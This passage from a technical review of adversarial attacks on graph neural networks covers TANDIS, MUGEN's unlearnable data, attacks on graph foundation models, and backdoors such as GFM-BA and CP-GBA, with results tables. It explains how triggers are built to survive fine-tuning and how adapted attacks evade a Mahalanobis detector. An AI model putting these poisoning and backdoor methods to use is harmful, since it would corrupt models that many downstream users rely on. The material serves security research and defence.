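| 1 | TANDIS | 19.2 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 4.9 |
| 5 | RL-S2V | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 16.6 |
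| 5 | GF-Attack | 22.6 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| 5 | TANDIS | 42.5 | 14.5 | 21.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| 20 | GF-Attack | 53.6 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 45.8 |
| 20 | TANDIS | 58.1 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 42.0 | 81.1 |

One change per target thus cut the GCN's accuracy from 81.6% to about 66%. The larger budgets are generous, since five changes are enough to remove all four links of an average Cora paper and add a new one. The budget is TANDIS's only stealth limit.

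Sharma and colleagues report that TANDIS reduces accuracy by over 50% more than GF-Attack on average. Its advantage is smaller in node classification, where TANDIS reduced accuracy by 31% and GF-Attack by 27%, averaged over Cora and Citeseer, all five victims and budgets of 1, 5, 10 and 20. On Citeseer alone, the two were almost equal. TANDIS did better on the other two tasks, where it matched or beat GF-Attack against nearly every victim on Cora and Citeseer.

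TANDIS is also fast once trained. On Pubmed, it found its changes more than 1,000 times faster than GF-Attack, and RL-S2V did not finish within 10 hours for any budget above one. These times exclude TANDIS's training, which took up to three hours per network. GF-Attack might therefore finish first for a single target on a small network, since it took about 13 seconds per node on Citeseer in Chang and colleagues' tests.

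Not knowing the victim model's type makes the attack less effective. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the GIN with a GCN, the attack did more damage to models that combine neighbours' features in a similar way, but less to P-GNN.

### One attack, but different targets for each task

TANDIS trains once per network, whatever the task. For a given target node and budget, it would produce the same altered graph whether the victim model was a node classifier or a link predictor. In principle, this gives it the cross-task transfer that GraphAttacker lacks.

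The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because the paper does not report whether one altered graph misled models for two tasks at once. Sharma and colleagues attacked each test node for node classification, and one node in each sampled pair for link prediction and pairwise classification. They then averaged the results for each task separately. If an attack misleads a classifier on 40% of nodes and a link predictor on 30%, both could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 30% of targets. Scoring each altered graph on both tasks would show the overlap without requiring new attacks.

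### When a changed neighbourhood does no harm

The effect of one change on Pubmed varied greatly with the task. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy under TANDIS.

| Victim | Node classification | Link prediction | Pairwise classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 41.6% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| GraphSAGE | 9.7% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| GAT | 20.9% | 7.4% | 1.2% |

Some of this gap may arise because TANDIS attacks only one of the two nodes in the pair tasks, and because different models were trained for each task. But the gap is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a distorted neighbourhood harms every task to a similar degree.

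The five accounts show how distortion can fail completely. The attack moves $t$ from the end of the chain $t$–$a$–$b$ to the end of the chain $t$–$c$–$d$. The distortion is 0.80, the highest possible in this graph, but if all the accounts have the same features, a GCN gives $t$ exactly the same representation as before. A graph classifier's output would not change either, because the graph still consists of one chain of three accounts and one of two. A link predictor's output for $t$–$a$ might change, since $a$ has lost a neighbour.

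Sharma and colleagues point out that this type of GNN gives identical representations to nodes whose neighbourhoods have the same structure. But their measure compares which nodes are in the neighbourhood, not their features or how they connect. A phishing account that had collected money from fifty other victims could have an entirely new neighbourhood and still look like a phishing account.

Features matter for the same reason. In the earlier example with three accounts, linking $a$ to $c$ gives a distortion of 1/3 whatever feature $c$ has. The fraud flag disappears if that feature is −2, but if it is 1, the result for $a$ rises from 1 to 1.15 and the flag stays.

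TANDIS probably works on citation networks because nearby papers tend to share a topic, so new neighbours usually bring different features. On Cora, links that caused more distortion tended to join less similar papers, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). Distortion also correlated weakly with low degree and high clustering around the new neighbour. Sharma and colleagues take the weak correlations as a sign that the attack would be hard to detect, but they did not test a detector.

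In link prediction, moving a node away from its old neighbours should make the model miss real links, but it can also lower the probability the model assigns to absent links, which could improve some of its predictions. The tests reported combined accuracy on equal numbers of real and absent links, which can hide these opposite effects.

Work on surrogates also suggests that node classification and link prediction can conflict. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) trained Metattack's surrogate to predict links as well as classes. On Citeseer, this weakened the attack on node classification: the victim's accuracy was 70.2% instead of 65.9%. The differences on three other networks were small, and on the political blogs the attack became slightly stronger.

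In graph classification, pooling would dilute the distortion of one node's neighbourhood, so an attack would need to disturb the representation of the whole graph. *PEANUT* (2026) does this by maximising the difference between the representations of the clean and altered graphs, and finds the attack effective against models that predict numerical properties of whole graphs.

Well-connected nodes are harder to mislead with other attacks and should also resist distortion. If a target already has 100 nodes in its neighbourhood, a link that brings in five more raises the distortion from 0 to only about 0.05.

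### What GraphAttacker gains from knowing the task

GraphAttacker needs a different task model for each task, but that model's feedback lets it avoid replacing neighbours with others that have the same effect.

On Cora, GraphAttacker misled a GCN on almost all targets by changing about six links for each, while TANDIS cut a GCN's accuracy by 47.2% with ten changes. The comparison is rough because GraphAttacker could make repeated attempts. Being able to retry until an attack works is part of the advantage of knowing the task, though, since an attacker using TANDIS cannot tell when to stop. An attacker who knows all the tasks can also optimise a single altered dataset against them together, as MUGEN does.

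The Ethereum fraudster could use TANDIS to choose one set of payments without knowing which models the exchange and the investigator run, but would have to send them without any sign of whether they would mislead either model.

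## MUGEN: one altered dataset for all three tasks

MUGEN also uses one set of changes to harm several tasks, but its purpose is to protect data. A data owner runs it on a dataset before release, so that models trained on the dataset without permission perform badly on clean data. Unlike TANDIS, MUGEN trains against the tasks themselves, so the owner has to specify the tasks in advance.

### Unlearnable examples

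Data altered in this way are called unlearnable examples, and they are a form of poisoning used for protection. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced them for images. Their method adds noise $\delta$ that makes the model's training error as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right].$$

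Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The noise makes the label easy to predict, so the model learns little from the image itself. Clean test images don't contain the noise, so the model classifies them poorly. On CIFAR-10, noise too faint for people to notice cut an image classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 19.9%.

The protection depends on the owner controlling almost all the data. When Huang and colleagues added noise to 80% of the images and left 20% clean, accuracy was 86.9%, slightly higher than the 84.3% from the clean images alone. An exchange could therefore protect account features drawn from its own customer records, but not Ethereum payments, because anyone can read the originals on the public ledger.

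Adversarial training also overcomes the noise, and it brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back up to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that adversarial changes to the protected images can raise the training error again, so the model can learn from them.

### Why one release has to cover several tasks

If the exchange releases its payment network with these account features, recipients could use it for node classification, graph classification or link prediction. Releasing separate versions, each protected against one task, would not prevent this, because recipients could look for a version that is still learnable for their purpose.

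Protection can fail even when only the training method changes. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that noise made for training with labels cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 14.7%. The same noise cut accuracy by only 0.2 points when a model first learned from the images without labels.

Earlier methods for graphs covered only graph classification. *Unlearnable Graph* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) changed up to 5% of the possible links and cut accuracy on COLLAB, a collection of collaboration networks, from 77.33% to 42.47%. Their longer paper, *GraphCloak* (2023), reports much smaller drops from changing links on COLLAB, between 0.5 and 14.8 points across four GNNs. The largest drop was for GraphSAGE, but random link changes alone cut its accuracy by 12.1 points. GraphCloak was more effective when it changed features or inserted a different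 small subgraph for each class. The inserted subgraphs cut a GCN's accuracy from 84.73% to 61.60%.

### How MUGEN changes features

MUGEN alters only node features and keeps all links and labels. Its shared GNN is the encoder, and each task has its own output function, or head. Liu and colleagues train the encoder and heads on the current altered data, then hold them fixed while adjusting the features, and repeat both steps.

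MUGEN can raise or lower a continuous feature $j$ by at most $\rho\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data and $\rho$ is normally 0.2. For example, if account balances have a standard deviation of 50 coins, each balance can change by up to 10 coins. On Cora and Pubmed, where training and test nodes belong to the same graph, MUGEN alters only the training nodes.

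Categorical features, such as an atom's element, need a different limit. In a graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ links, the number of nodes that may change category is

$$B = \left\lfloor\min\left(\frac{E}{10},\ 0.05V^2\right)\right\rfloor.$$

A molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds can therefore have two relabelled atoms. This rule comes from GraphCloak, but MUGEN chooses the categories differently. GraphCloak samples them from probabilities, and on MUTAG its feature changes left a GCN's accuracy at 83.3%, the same as on clean data. MUGEN uses gradients only to shortlist changes, then computes the exact loss for each one, much as Nettack scores links, and accepts a change only if the loss falls. In a direct comparison on MUTAG, this search cut graph classification accuracy by 20 to 25 points, while the sampling method cut it by 7 to 18.

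### The separability objective

Liu and colleagues found that lowering the task losses alone often gave weak protection. Their Task-Aligned Separability Objective (TASO) adds a measure from Ren and colleagues that rewards changes for grouping examples tightly by class. For $C$ classes, let $\mu_c$ be the average representation of class $c$, and $s_c$ the average distance of its members from $\mu_c$. The separability loss is

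$$L_{\text{CSD}} = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c\ne c'}\frac{s_c+s_{c'}+\epsilon}{\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose two accounts in one class have representations 0 and 2, and two in another class have 3 and 5. The class averages are 1 and 4, each class has a spread of 1, and the loss is $2/3 \approx 0.67$. If the changes move the representations to 0.5, 1.5, 4 and 5, the loss falls to $1/3.5 \approx 0.29$. A model can now separate the classes more easily, but partly because of features that the owner has altered.

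MUGEN computes this loss for each task $t$ from the representations that the task's head takes as input. It can also apply the formula to the feature changes themselves instead of the encoder's output. The complete objective for the changes is

$$L_{\text{pert}} = \lambda_{\text{task}}\sum_t w_tL_t + \lambda_{\text{CSD}}\sum_t w_tL_{\text{CSD}}^{t}.$$

$L_t$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $w_t$ is the weight of each task, and the two $\lambda$ values balance prediction against separability. There is no proof that a low value makes a dataset unlearnable. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods for unlearnable examples rely mainly on empirical heuristics.

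### When the tasks conflict

The gradient of $L_{\text{pert}}$ is a weighted sum of the tasks' gradients, and MUGEN has no separate rule for handling conflicts between those gradients. For continuous features, one version of the update uses only the sign of the sum and moves every value by the same amount.

For example, two feature values might have a node classification gradient of (3, 1) and a graph classification gradient of (−2, 1). With equal weights, the gradients sum to (1, 2). Both signs are positive, so both values decrease by a step $\eta$. To a first approximation, the node loss falls by $4\eta$, but the graph loss rises by $\eta$. The owner would gain protection against node classification and lose some against graph classification.

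*MTL-UE* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which extends unlearnable examples to images with several labels, describes remedies for similar conflicts in ordinary multi-task training. One of them, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. In the example, it changes the sum to (0.5, 3.5), and a small step proportional to this sum lowers both losses. Both components are still positive, however, so PCGrad would not change the sign-based update. MUGEN also has a version that scales each node's gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and PCGrad could help there.

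Conflicts can ruin protection when there are many tasks. Yu and colleagues combined noise patterns for 40 yes-or-no questions about faces. When they averaged one set of patterns, models still reached 91.07% accuracy, compared with 91.11% on clean data. Placing each task's pattern in its own patch of the image reduced accuracy to 78.12%, and their best generator, which learns to combine the tasks, reduced it to 58.73%.

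MUGEN's own experiments suggest a conflict between just two tasks. Liu and colleagues compared TASO with ordinary prediction losses on PROTEINS-full, giving these changes in score relative to training on clean data:

| Task and objective | GAT | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph accuracy, prediction losses | −0.107 | +0.009 | −0.018 | −0.098 |
| Graph accuracy, TASO | −0.205 | −0.161 | −0.170 | −0.250 |
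| Node F1, prediction losses | −0.142 | −0.061 | −0.063 | −0.336 |
| Node F1, TASO | −0.139 | −0.011 | −0.036 | −0.140 |

TASO improved protection against graph classification for every GNN, but weakened it against node classification. Liu and colleagues conclude that TASO gives stronger protection across the datasets, which is true for node classification on Cora but not here. The trade-off may arise because the same limited feature changes have to carry information about both the node's class and the graph's class. Different task weights might restore the balance between the two tasks.

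### Results on the three tasks

Liu and colleagues tested MUGEN on five datasets with four GNNs, or backends: GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE. The table shows scores for GNNs trained on clean and protected data, where each GNN is the same type as the one used to create the protection. Graph classification scores are Macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, and node classification scores are F1.

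| Task and dataset | GAT | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, MUTAG | 0.815 → 0.515 | 0.883 → 0.660 | 0.826 → 0.488 | 0.859 → 0.552 |
| Graph, ENZYMES | 0.512 → 0.222 | 0.512 → 0.225 | 0.579 → 0.190 | 0.705 → 0.198 |
| Graph, PROTEINS-full | 0.641 → 0.488 | 0.675 → 0.510 | 0.632 → 0.369 | 0.642 → 0.363 |
| Node, ENZYMES | 0.737 → 0.714 | 0.723 → 0.705 | 0.782 → 0.768 | 0.956 → 0.941 |
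| Node, PROTEINS-full | 0.642 → 0.504 | 0.657 → 0.629 | 0.712 → 0.651 | 0.860 → 0.657 |
| Node, Cora | 0.876 → 0.796 | 0.864 → 0.808 | 0.869 → 0.810 | 0.868 → 0.789 |
| Node, Pubmed | 0.889 → 0.641 | 0.901 → 0.661 | 0.897 → 0.644 | 0.900 → 0.705 |

Graph classification performance on ENZYMES fell almost to the level of random guessing among six classes. Node classification on the same dataset lost at most 0.023, so the dataset was still usable for that task. Random changes of similar size usually had little effect, except on MUTAG, where they caused about half of the GCN's loss.

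For link prediction on Cora, the AUC (how often the model ranks a real link above an absent one) fell from 0.950 to 0.884 for GAT and from 0.835 to 0.756 for GCN. It fell by 0.143 for GIN and 0.062 for GraphSAGE. On Pubmed, the drops were only 0.012 to 0.022. Some test links could involve altered training nodes, so part of the drop may come from altered inputs at prediction time rather than from what the model learned.

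Link prediction is probably hard to prevent because MUGEN leaves the links unchanged. MUGEN also offers no protection against a learner that discards the features and uses DeepWalk, which needs only the links.

No dataset in the experiments covered all three tasks. ENZYMES and PROTEINS-full were used for node and graph classification, Cora and Pubmed for node classification and link prediction, and MUTAG for graph classification only. Liu and colleagues left out link prediction on collections of graphs because models performed poorly on it even with clean data. MUTAG was also the only dataset with categorical changes, so the search for those changes has not been tested on two tasks at once.

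How the unauthorised learner trains could matter too. In the formal setup, the learner trains an encoder with heads for the tasks, but someone interested in one task would probably train a model for that task alone. Yu and colleagues found that protection can be much weaker against such single-task models. With all 40 face tasks, error-minimising noise cut the average accuracy of a multi-task model from 91.11% to 75.66%, but that of single-task models only from 90.35% to 89.91%.

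### Other backends and training methods

Owners don't know which type of GNN a learner will use, so Liu and colleagues created protected data with each of the four types and trained the other three on it. The average score fell in all 108 combinations of dataset, task and GNN pair, but some drops were smaller than the variation between the three runs. For graph classification on PROTEINS-full, changes made with GraphSAGE lowered a GCN's score by 0.035, with a standard deviation of 0.104, while changes made with GIN lowered GraphSAGE's score by 0.355.

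The experiments covered three ways of training: ordinary training with labels, GraphMAE and GRACE. GraphMAE hides some node features and trains a model to reconstruct them. GRACE trains a model to match nodes across two randomly altered copies of a graph. The protected data came from training with labels, but they still lowered scores on PROTEINS-full:

| Training method and GNN | Node F1 | Graph Macro-F1 |
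|---|---|---|
| GraphMAE, GAT | 0.577 → 0.499 | 0.759 → 0.557 |
| GraphMAE, GCN | 0.600 → 0.503 | 0.756 → 0.586 |
| GraphMAE, GIN | 0.603 → 0.499 | 0.724 → 0.606 |
| GraphMAE, GraphSAGE | 0.606 → 0.514 | 0.754 → 0.482 |
| GRACE, GCN | 0.626 → 0.504 | 0.720 → 0.623 |

This is a much better result than Ren and colleagues got with the original noise on images, although random changes caused about half of the drop in node F1 with GRACE.

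Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the protection on PROTEINS-full with adversarial training and with data augmentation that randomly hid features or dropped links. Models trained on the protected data still did worse than those trained on randomly altered data, and did not recover their clean performance. The adversarial training used moderate budgets, so a stronger version might recover more.

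None of these methods was designed to find and remove MUGEN's changes. On Cora, where most feature values are zero, small changes can turn zeros into tiny nonzero values, which a learner could set back to zero. Testing this would show whether MUGEN still protects the data from someone who knows how it works.

### How MUGEN differs from GraphAttacker

| | GraphAttacker | MUGEN |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A separate altered graph for each target and task | One altered dataset for all chosen tasks |
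| What changes | Links, features or both | Features only |
| When it acts | Mainly after the victim model is trained | Before the learner trains a model |
| Similarity discriminator | Yes | No |

MUGEN is not a GAN. It has no generator network, and its model and feature changes both reduce the same loss, whereas GraphAttacker's generator is trained against a similarity discriminator. Creating a protected dataset took at most 12 minutes in the experiments, and the owner has to do it only once.

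MUGEN has no discriminator, so the size limits are its only stealth constraint. Liu and colleagues compared the distributions of original and altered features but did not run anomaly detectors. Liu, Fan and colleagues ran seven anomaly detectors on GraphCloak's altered graphs. A discriminator could make MUGEN's changes harder to detect, but it might weaken the protection by discouraging the clear class patterns that TASO creates.

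### Joint optimisation or cross-task transfer

MUGEN's results on different tasks come from joint optimisation, because every task tested also contributed to the loss used to alter the data. On PROTEINS-full, for example, one released dataset harms both node and graph classification because MUGEN optimised it for both. The tests on other GNNs measure transfer between models, and those with GraphMAE and GRACE measure transfer between training methods, but none measures transfer to a task left out of the loss.

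To measure this, Liu and colleagues could optimise a release for node classification alone and train a graph classifier on it. They would also need to compare the result with those from random changes and from a release optimised for both tasks.

Evidence from images suggests that protection may not extend to a task the owner leaves out. Yu and colleagues protected face photographs against models that predict race and gender, but deliberately left age learnable. A model trained only to predict age reached 57.1% accuracy, compared with 60.5% on clean photographs. Age accuracy fell further, from 60.3% to 52.6%, in models trained on all three tasks together, probably because the shared encoder learned some of the noise meant for the other tasks.

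## Graph foundation models: attacking a representation shared by many tasks

MUGEN's encoder serves several tasks but learns from one dataset at a time. The developer of a graph foundation model instead trains it once on graphs from several domains, such as citations and online shopping, and other people then apply it to new graphs with little or no further training. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the progression from methods like DeepWalk, through GNNs trained for one task, to these models, whose representations people can reuse across graphs, domains and tasks.

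An ordinary GCN cannot transfer directly to a graph with different features, because its first weight matrix has one row per feature. A GCN trained on the words in papers, for example, has no weights for the payments of an Ethereum account. A foundation model therefore first converts every graph to a common form.

Every prediction depends on this conversion, which could make it a single point of failure. Tampering with the model before its release could affect everyone who uses it, while altering one graph affects only predictions about that graph, though these may cover several tasks. If the exchange and the investigator used the same foundation model, the node classifier and the link predictor would both depend on the same conversion of the fraudster's payments.

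An attack on a shared representation can make one task fail without the other. Suppose an account's representation is (1, 0), the node classifier uses only the first number and the link predictor uses only the second. Payments that move the representation to (−1, 0) change the account's predicted class but none of its predicted links.

### Kumar and Mishra's attack

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, call the conversion the alignment map, $\Phi$. A second part of the model, the decoder $g$, turns the representation into a prediction. For an input $x$ (the links, features and text of a graph) with labels $y$, the attack looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

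$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(g(\Phi(x+\delta)),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le B,$$

where $L$ is the task's loss and $B$ the budget. It searches in the same way as PGD, then converts the result to a valid input.

Kumar and Mishra also tried to disrupt the representation without using the task's loss. This worked less well because the disruption is at its minimum on the clean graph, so its gradient there is almost zero. On an artificial graph, the attack removed 59% of the model's accuracy without the task's loss and 92.5% with it. Although the main attack targets a representation that many tasks share, it therefore needs a task and its labels, which makes it closer to GraphAttacker than to TANDIS.

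They attacked six public models, which build the shared representation in different ways:

- OpenGraph and AnyGraph use a singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks the adjacency matrix into patterns of connection ordered by strength. Each node's representation describes its part in the strongest patterns.
- OFA and ZeroG use a language encoder to represent both the nodes' texts and short descriptions of the classes. A node gets the class with the most similar description.
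- GFT replaces each node's representation with the nearest entries in a fixed list, called a codebook.
- GraphAny solves several simple linear classifiers on the new graph and combines their outputs with weights learned in advance.

The next table gives the share of the model's clean performance that the attacks removed, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The "input" columns cover changes an attacker could make to the graph or text, and the last column covers changes made directly to the representation.

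| Model | What the input attack changes | Input, highest | Input, average | Representation, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 98% | 76% | 99% |
| ZeroG | Class descriptions | 69% | 32% | 100% |
| OFA | Class descriptions | 63% | 59% | 100% |
| AnyGraph | Links | 47% | 31% | 82% |
| OpenGraph | Links | 30% | 17% | 99% |
| GFT | No input attack available | – | – | 71% |

### Attacks through the input

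At their peak, the input attacks removed more than half of the clean performance on three of the six models. GraphAny was the most vulnerable. On Cora, changing about four feature entries per node removed 52% of its accuracy, while random changes of the same size removed 2 to 5%.

For OFA and ZeroG, the attack swaps up to eight words in each class description and keeps the new text similar to the old. One edit affects every node, because the model compares all of them with the same description. But on two social networks with only two classes, no edit lowered ZeroG's accuracy. The classifier's operator would normally write these descriptions, so the Ethereum fraudster could not change the exchange's definition of a phishing account. Kumar and Mishra replaced OFA's trained decoder with a simpler one, which makes the OFA results less certain.

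The link attacks on OpenGraph were weak, partly because of the SVD. To a first approximation, a changed link shifts pattern $q_k$ by

$$dq_k = \sum_{m \ne k}\frac{q_m^{T}\,d\bar{A}\,q_k}{\lambda_k - \lambda_m}\,q_m,$$

where $d\bar{A}$ is the change in the normalised adjacency matrix and $\lambda_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$. In OpenGraph's graphs, neighbouring strengths typically differ by only about 0.0004, so the formula multiplies a small change by about 2,500. That sounds like a weakness, but the patterns that mix most are nearly tied in strength, and mixing them hardly affects the decoder. An ordinary gradient attack left this term out and slightly improved OpenGraph's accuracy. A version that included it removed 15% with a tenth of the links changed, compared with 3% for random changes.

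The older PGD attack did more damage to OpenGraph than Kumar and Mishra's own attack. They used PGD to alter links against a surrogate GCN, then gave the altered graphs to OpenGraph. With 20% of the links changed, PGD removed 63% of OpenGraph's accuracy on Pubmed and 25% on Cora, while their own attack removed 30% and 4%. On Cora, random changes also did more damage than their attack. By their threshold of one half, input attacks therefore succeeded on four of the six models, not three. The link and feature attacks had no stealth limit apart from the budget, and 20% of all links is four times what GraphAttacker could change in node classification.

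### Is the shared representation unusually fragile?

The attacks on the representation removed 71 to 100% of performance, but any model will fail if an attacker can change its internal representation enough. Kumar and Mishra therefore measured how large a change, as a fraction of the representation's length, halved the model's accuracy. They ran the same test on a GCN, GraphSAGE and a GAT, each trained on a single citation network.

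| Model | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GNNs | 0.48–0.70 |
| GraphAny | 0.62 |
| AnyGraph | 0.56 |
| OpenGraph | 0.12 |

GraphAny and AnyGraph were about as fragile as ordinary GNNs, so sharing a representation across domains had not made them weaker. OpenGraph failed with only a fifth as much perturbation. On Cora, its own decoder failed at a perturbation of 0.15, while simple classifiers trained on its representation failed at 0.04 and 0.09, so the weakness lies in the representation itself.

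The text models OFA and ZeroG failed at about 0.14, almost as early as OpenGraph, yet Kumar and Mishra treat OpenGraph as the only exception. They don't count the text models because a simple classifier on the same text embeddings fails just as early, but a simple classifier on OpenGraph's representation also fails as early as OpenGraph does. All three models are fragile compared with ordinary GNNs, but not compared with simple classifiers on the same representation.

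An attacker also gains little from a fragile representation that they cannot alter. Changing the representation directly cut OpenGraph's accuracy on Cora from 75% to 1%, but Kumar and Mishra's changes to a fifth of the links barely affected it.

### Detecting attacked representations

None of the defences Kumar and Mishra tested worked against an attacker who knew about them. For example, standardising GraphAny's internal values cut the loss from 38% to 11%, but an attack adapted to this defence raised it to 39%.

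They had more success with detection. Their detector learns the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of clean representations, then scores a new representation $r$ by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(r) = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)}.$$

This measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. If one number normally varies by 1 and another, independently, by 10, a shift of 5 counts as 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

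With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, the detector found every attacked input for GraphAny and GFT, but only 8% for ZeroG. Clean representations in GraphAny and GFT vary in only about three to five independent directions, so an attack stands out. ZeroG's vary in about 73, which makes an attack harder to detect. On a network of 25 million Ethereum accounts, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 1.25 million false alarms.

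The perfect scores also seem to come from changes made inside the models. GFT has no input attack, and the GraphAny attack in this test removed 37% of accuracy, far less than the feature attack in the main results. When Kumar and Mishra adapted the GraphAny attack to avoid detection, the detector did little better than chance, but the attack removed only 12% of accuracy. Adapting the GFT attack increased the accuracy it removed from 48% to 58% and lowered the detector's AUC from 1.00 to 0.87. Kumar and Mishra don't report what share of the adapted attacks the detector would find at the 5% setting.

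### Transfer between datasets and between tasks

Kumar and Mishra emphasise transfer between domains. They computed one vector on Cora and added it, unchanged, to the text representations of nodes in other networks. An unrestricted vector removed 76% of accuracy on Cora but only 6% on Pubmed, no more than a random vector did. When they restricted the vector to the 16 main directions of the shared representation, it removed 51% on Cora and 22% on Pubmed.

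Both networks consist of papers and citations, so the change of domain is modest. In other tests, vectors made on Cora affected ZeroG's predictions for Reddit no more than random vectors did. In all these tests, the task was node classification and the attacker changed the representation directly.

Kumar and Mishra also tested a second task, link prediction, on AnyGraph. They measured Recall@20, the share of a node's real links among the model's 20 highest-ranked candidates. Changing links reduced this score by 11 to 47%, depending on the network. The method can therefore be adapted to link prediction, but they trained these attacks against AnyGraph's own loss and did not test transfer between tasks.

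A smaller experiment by Kumar and Mishra comes closer. They used OpenGraph, which classified nodes, to choose which links to change, then applied those changes to AnyGraph, which predicted links. They also did the reverse. The table gives the loss when the attack changed 20% of the links.

| Changes made against | Applied to | Network | Loss | Loss from random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGraph (nodes) | AnyGraph (links) | Cora | 4.9% | 0.8% |
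| OpenGraph (nodes) | AnyGraph (links) | Citeseer | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| AnyGraph (links) | OpenGraph (nodes) | Cora | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| AnyGraph (links) | OpenGraph (nodes) | Citeseer | 9.5% | 7.5% |

Both the model and the task change here, although Kumar and Mishra present this as transfer between models. Changes made to attack the node classifier somewhat harmed the link predictor, while attacks in the other direction were barely better than chance. The effects are small for such a large budget, and each figure averages only two runs. A cleaner test would attach two decoders to the same representation, so that only the task differed.

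### GFM-BA

A backdoor could exploit the shared model more directly. Dyn-Backdoor's attacker had to know the task to pair a trigger with an answer, but someone who attacks a foundation model during pre-training does not know which classes its users will need. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with GFM-BA, which links triggers to locations in the representation space instead of to classes.

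The attacker first picks a set of target representations from the nodes of the pre-training graphs. Each new pick is the one furthest from those already chosen. If the points were at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 on a line and the attacker started at 0, the next picks would be 10 and 5. Spreading the targets out makes them more likely to fall into different classes later.

A small network then generates a trigger for each combination of node and target. The trigger consists of three new nodes, all linked to each other and with identical features. If $\phi$ is the encoder, $e_j$ the target representation, $x_i$ the features of the node under attack and $x_{ij}$ those of the trigger, training minimises a weighted combination that includes

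$$L_{\text{eff}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\text{sim}\big(\phi(G_i \text{ with trigger}),\,e_j\big)\right], \qquad L_{\text{ste}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\text{sim}(x_i,\,x_{ij})\right],$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The first term moves the node's representation towards the target, and the second keeps the trigger's features similar to the node's. GFM-BA has a generator but no discriminator, so this second term does the work that a similarity discriminator would do in a GAN.

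A third term is meant to keep the attack working after users fine-tune the encoder. Luo and colleagues blend pre-training graphs to simulate unfamiliar ones and estimate which weights fine-tuning would change most. They randomly perturb those weights while training the generator, so that the triggers rely on the more stable weights.

Once someone has built a classifier on the encoder, the attacker tries a few triggers and uses one that produces the desired class. This requires feedback from the victim, which TANDIS does not need.

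Luo and colleagues tested GFM-BA on three foundation models and five networks, with only a few labelled nodes for each new network. The triggers succeeded on 93 to 100% of nodes when any fixed class counted as success, and on 79 to 100% when the attacker had to produce a chosen class. An earlier attack, CrossBA, succeeded on 74 to 100% in the first case but only 8 to 33% in the second. CrossBA always steers nodes to one class that the attacker cannot choose, so on a network with seven classes, even a perfect attack produces the desired class only one time in seven.

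Removing links between nodes with very different features left GFM-BA's success rate at 81 to 100%, but this is a lenient test because GFM-BA trains its triggers to have similar features. Fine-tuning the encoder lowered the success rate by 0.6 to 4 percentage points in tests on two of the models.

GFM-BA also never changes the encoder's weights. Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who controls pre-training, but the generator exploits weaknesses that a clean encoder already has. Someone who only downloaded a public model and had suitable graphs could probably train the same triggers, in which case getting the encoder from a trusted developer would not protect against the attack.

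The attacker doesn't know the classes or the network of the later task, but that task was node classification in every test. The same trigger might also mislead a link predictor, since it shifts the representation that the predictor would use, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

### Backdoors that work across training methods

*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) states that "existing graph backdoor attacks are task-specific" and names attacks across tasks as a direction for future work. The claim still holds if it means that no single trigger works on several tasks, but some methods can be adapted to more than one task. Liu and Li describe GTA as an attack on both node and graph classification. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, later tested a backdoor on node classification,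 graph classification and link prediction, mostly with different datasets for each.

The CP-GBA attack transfers between ways of training a model. The paper that introduced it shows that earlier triggers depend heavily on how the victim was trained. DPGBA, which trains its trigger generator against an outlier detector, succeeded on 92.6% of targets in Pubmed when the victim was a GAT trained with labels. Against GraphPrompt, which adapts a pre-trained model by adding a small set of learned values called a prompt, it succeeded on 19.6%.

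CP-GBA selects typical subgraphs around nodes of the target class, then optimises them as triggers while training prompts and a classifier. Averaged over the training methods, it succeeded on 92 to 96% of targets across four networks. All the tests used node classification.

### How robust current models are

*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models that classify nodes in new graphs without further training. Some predict with a GNN, while others give the graph to a large language model as text or learned tokens. The structural attack is SGA, the gradient-based method that works on small subgraphs. It uses a surrogate GCN to choose which links to change. The text attack uses a language model to rewrite the texts of 10 to 40% of the test nodes. The table shows the average relative fall in accuracy.

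| Type of model | Links changed | Node texts changed |
|---|---|---|
| GNN-based predictors | 18.37% | 8.28% |
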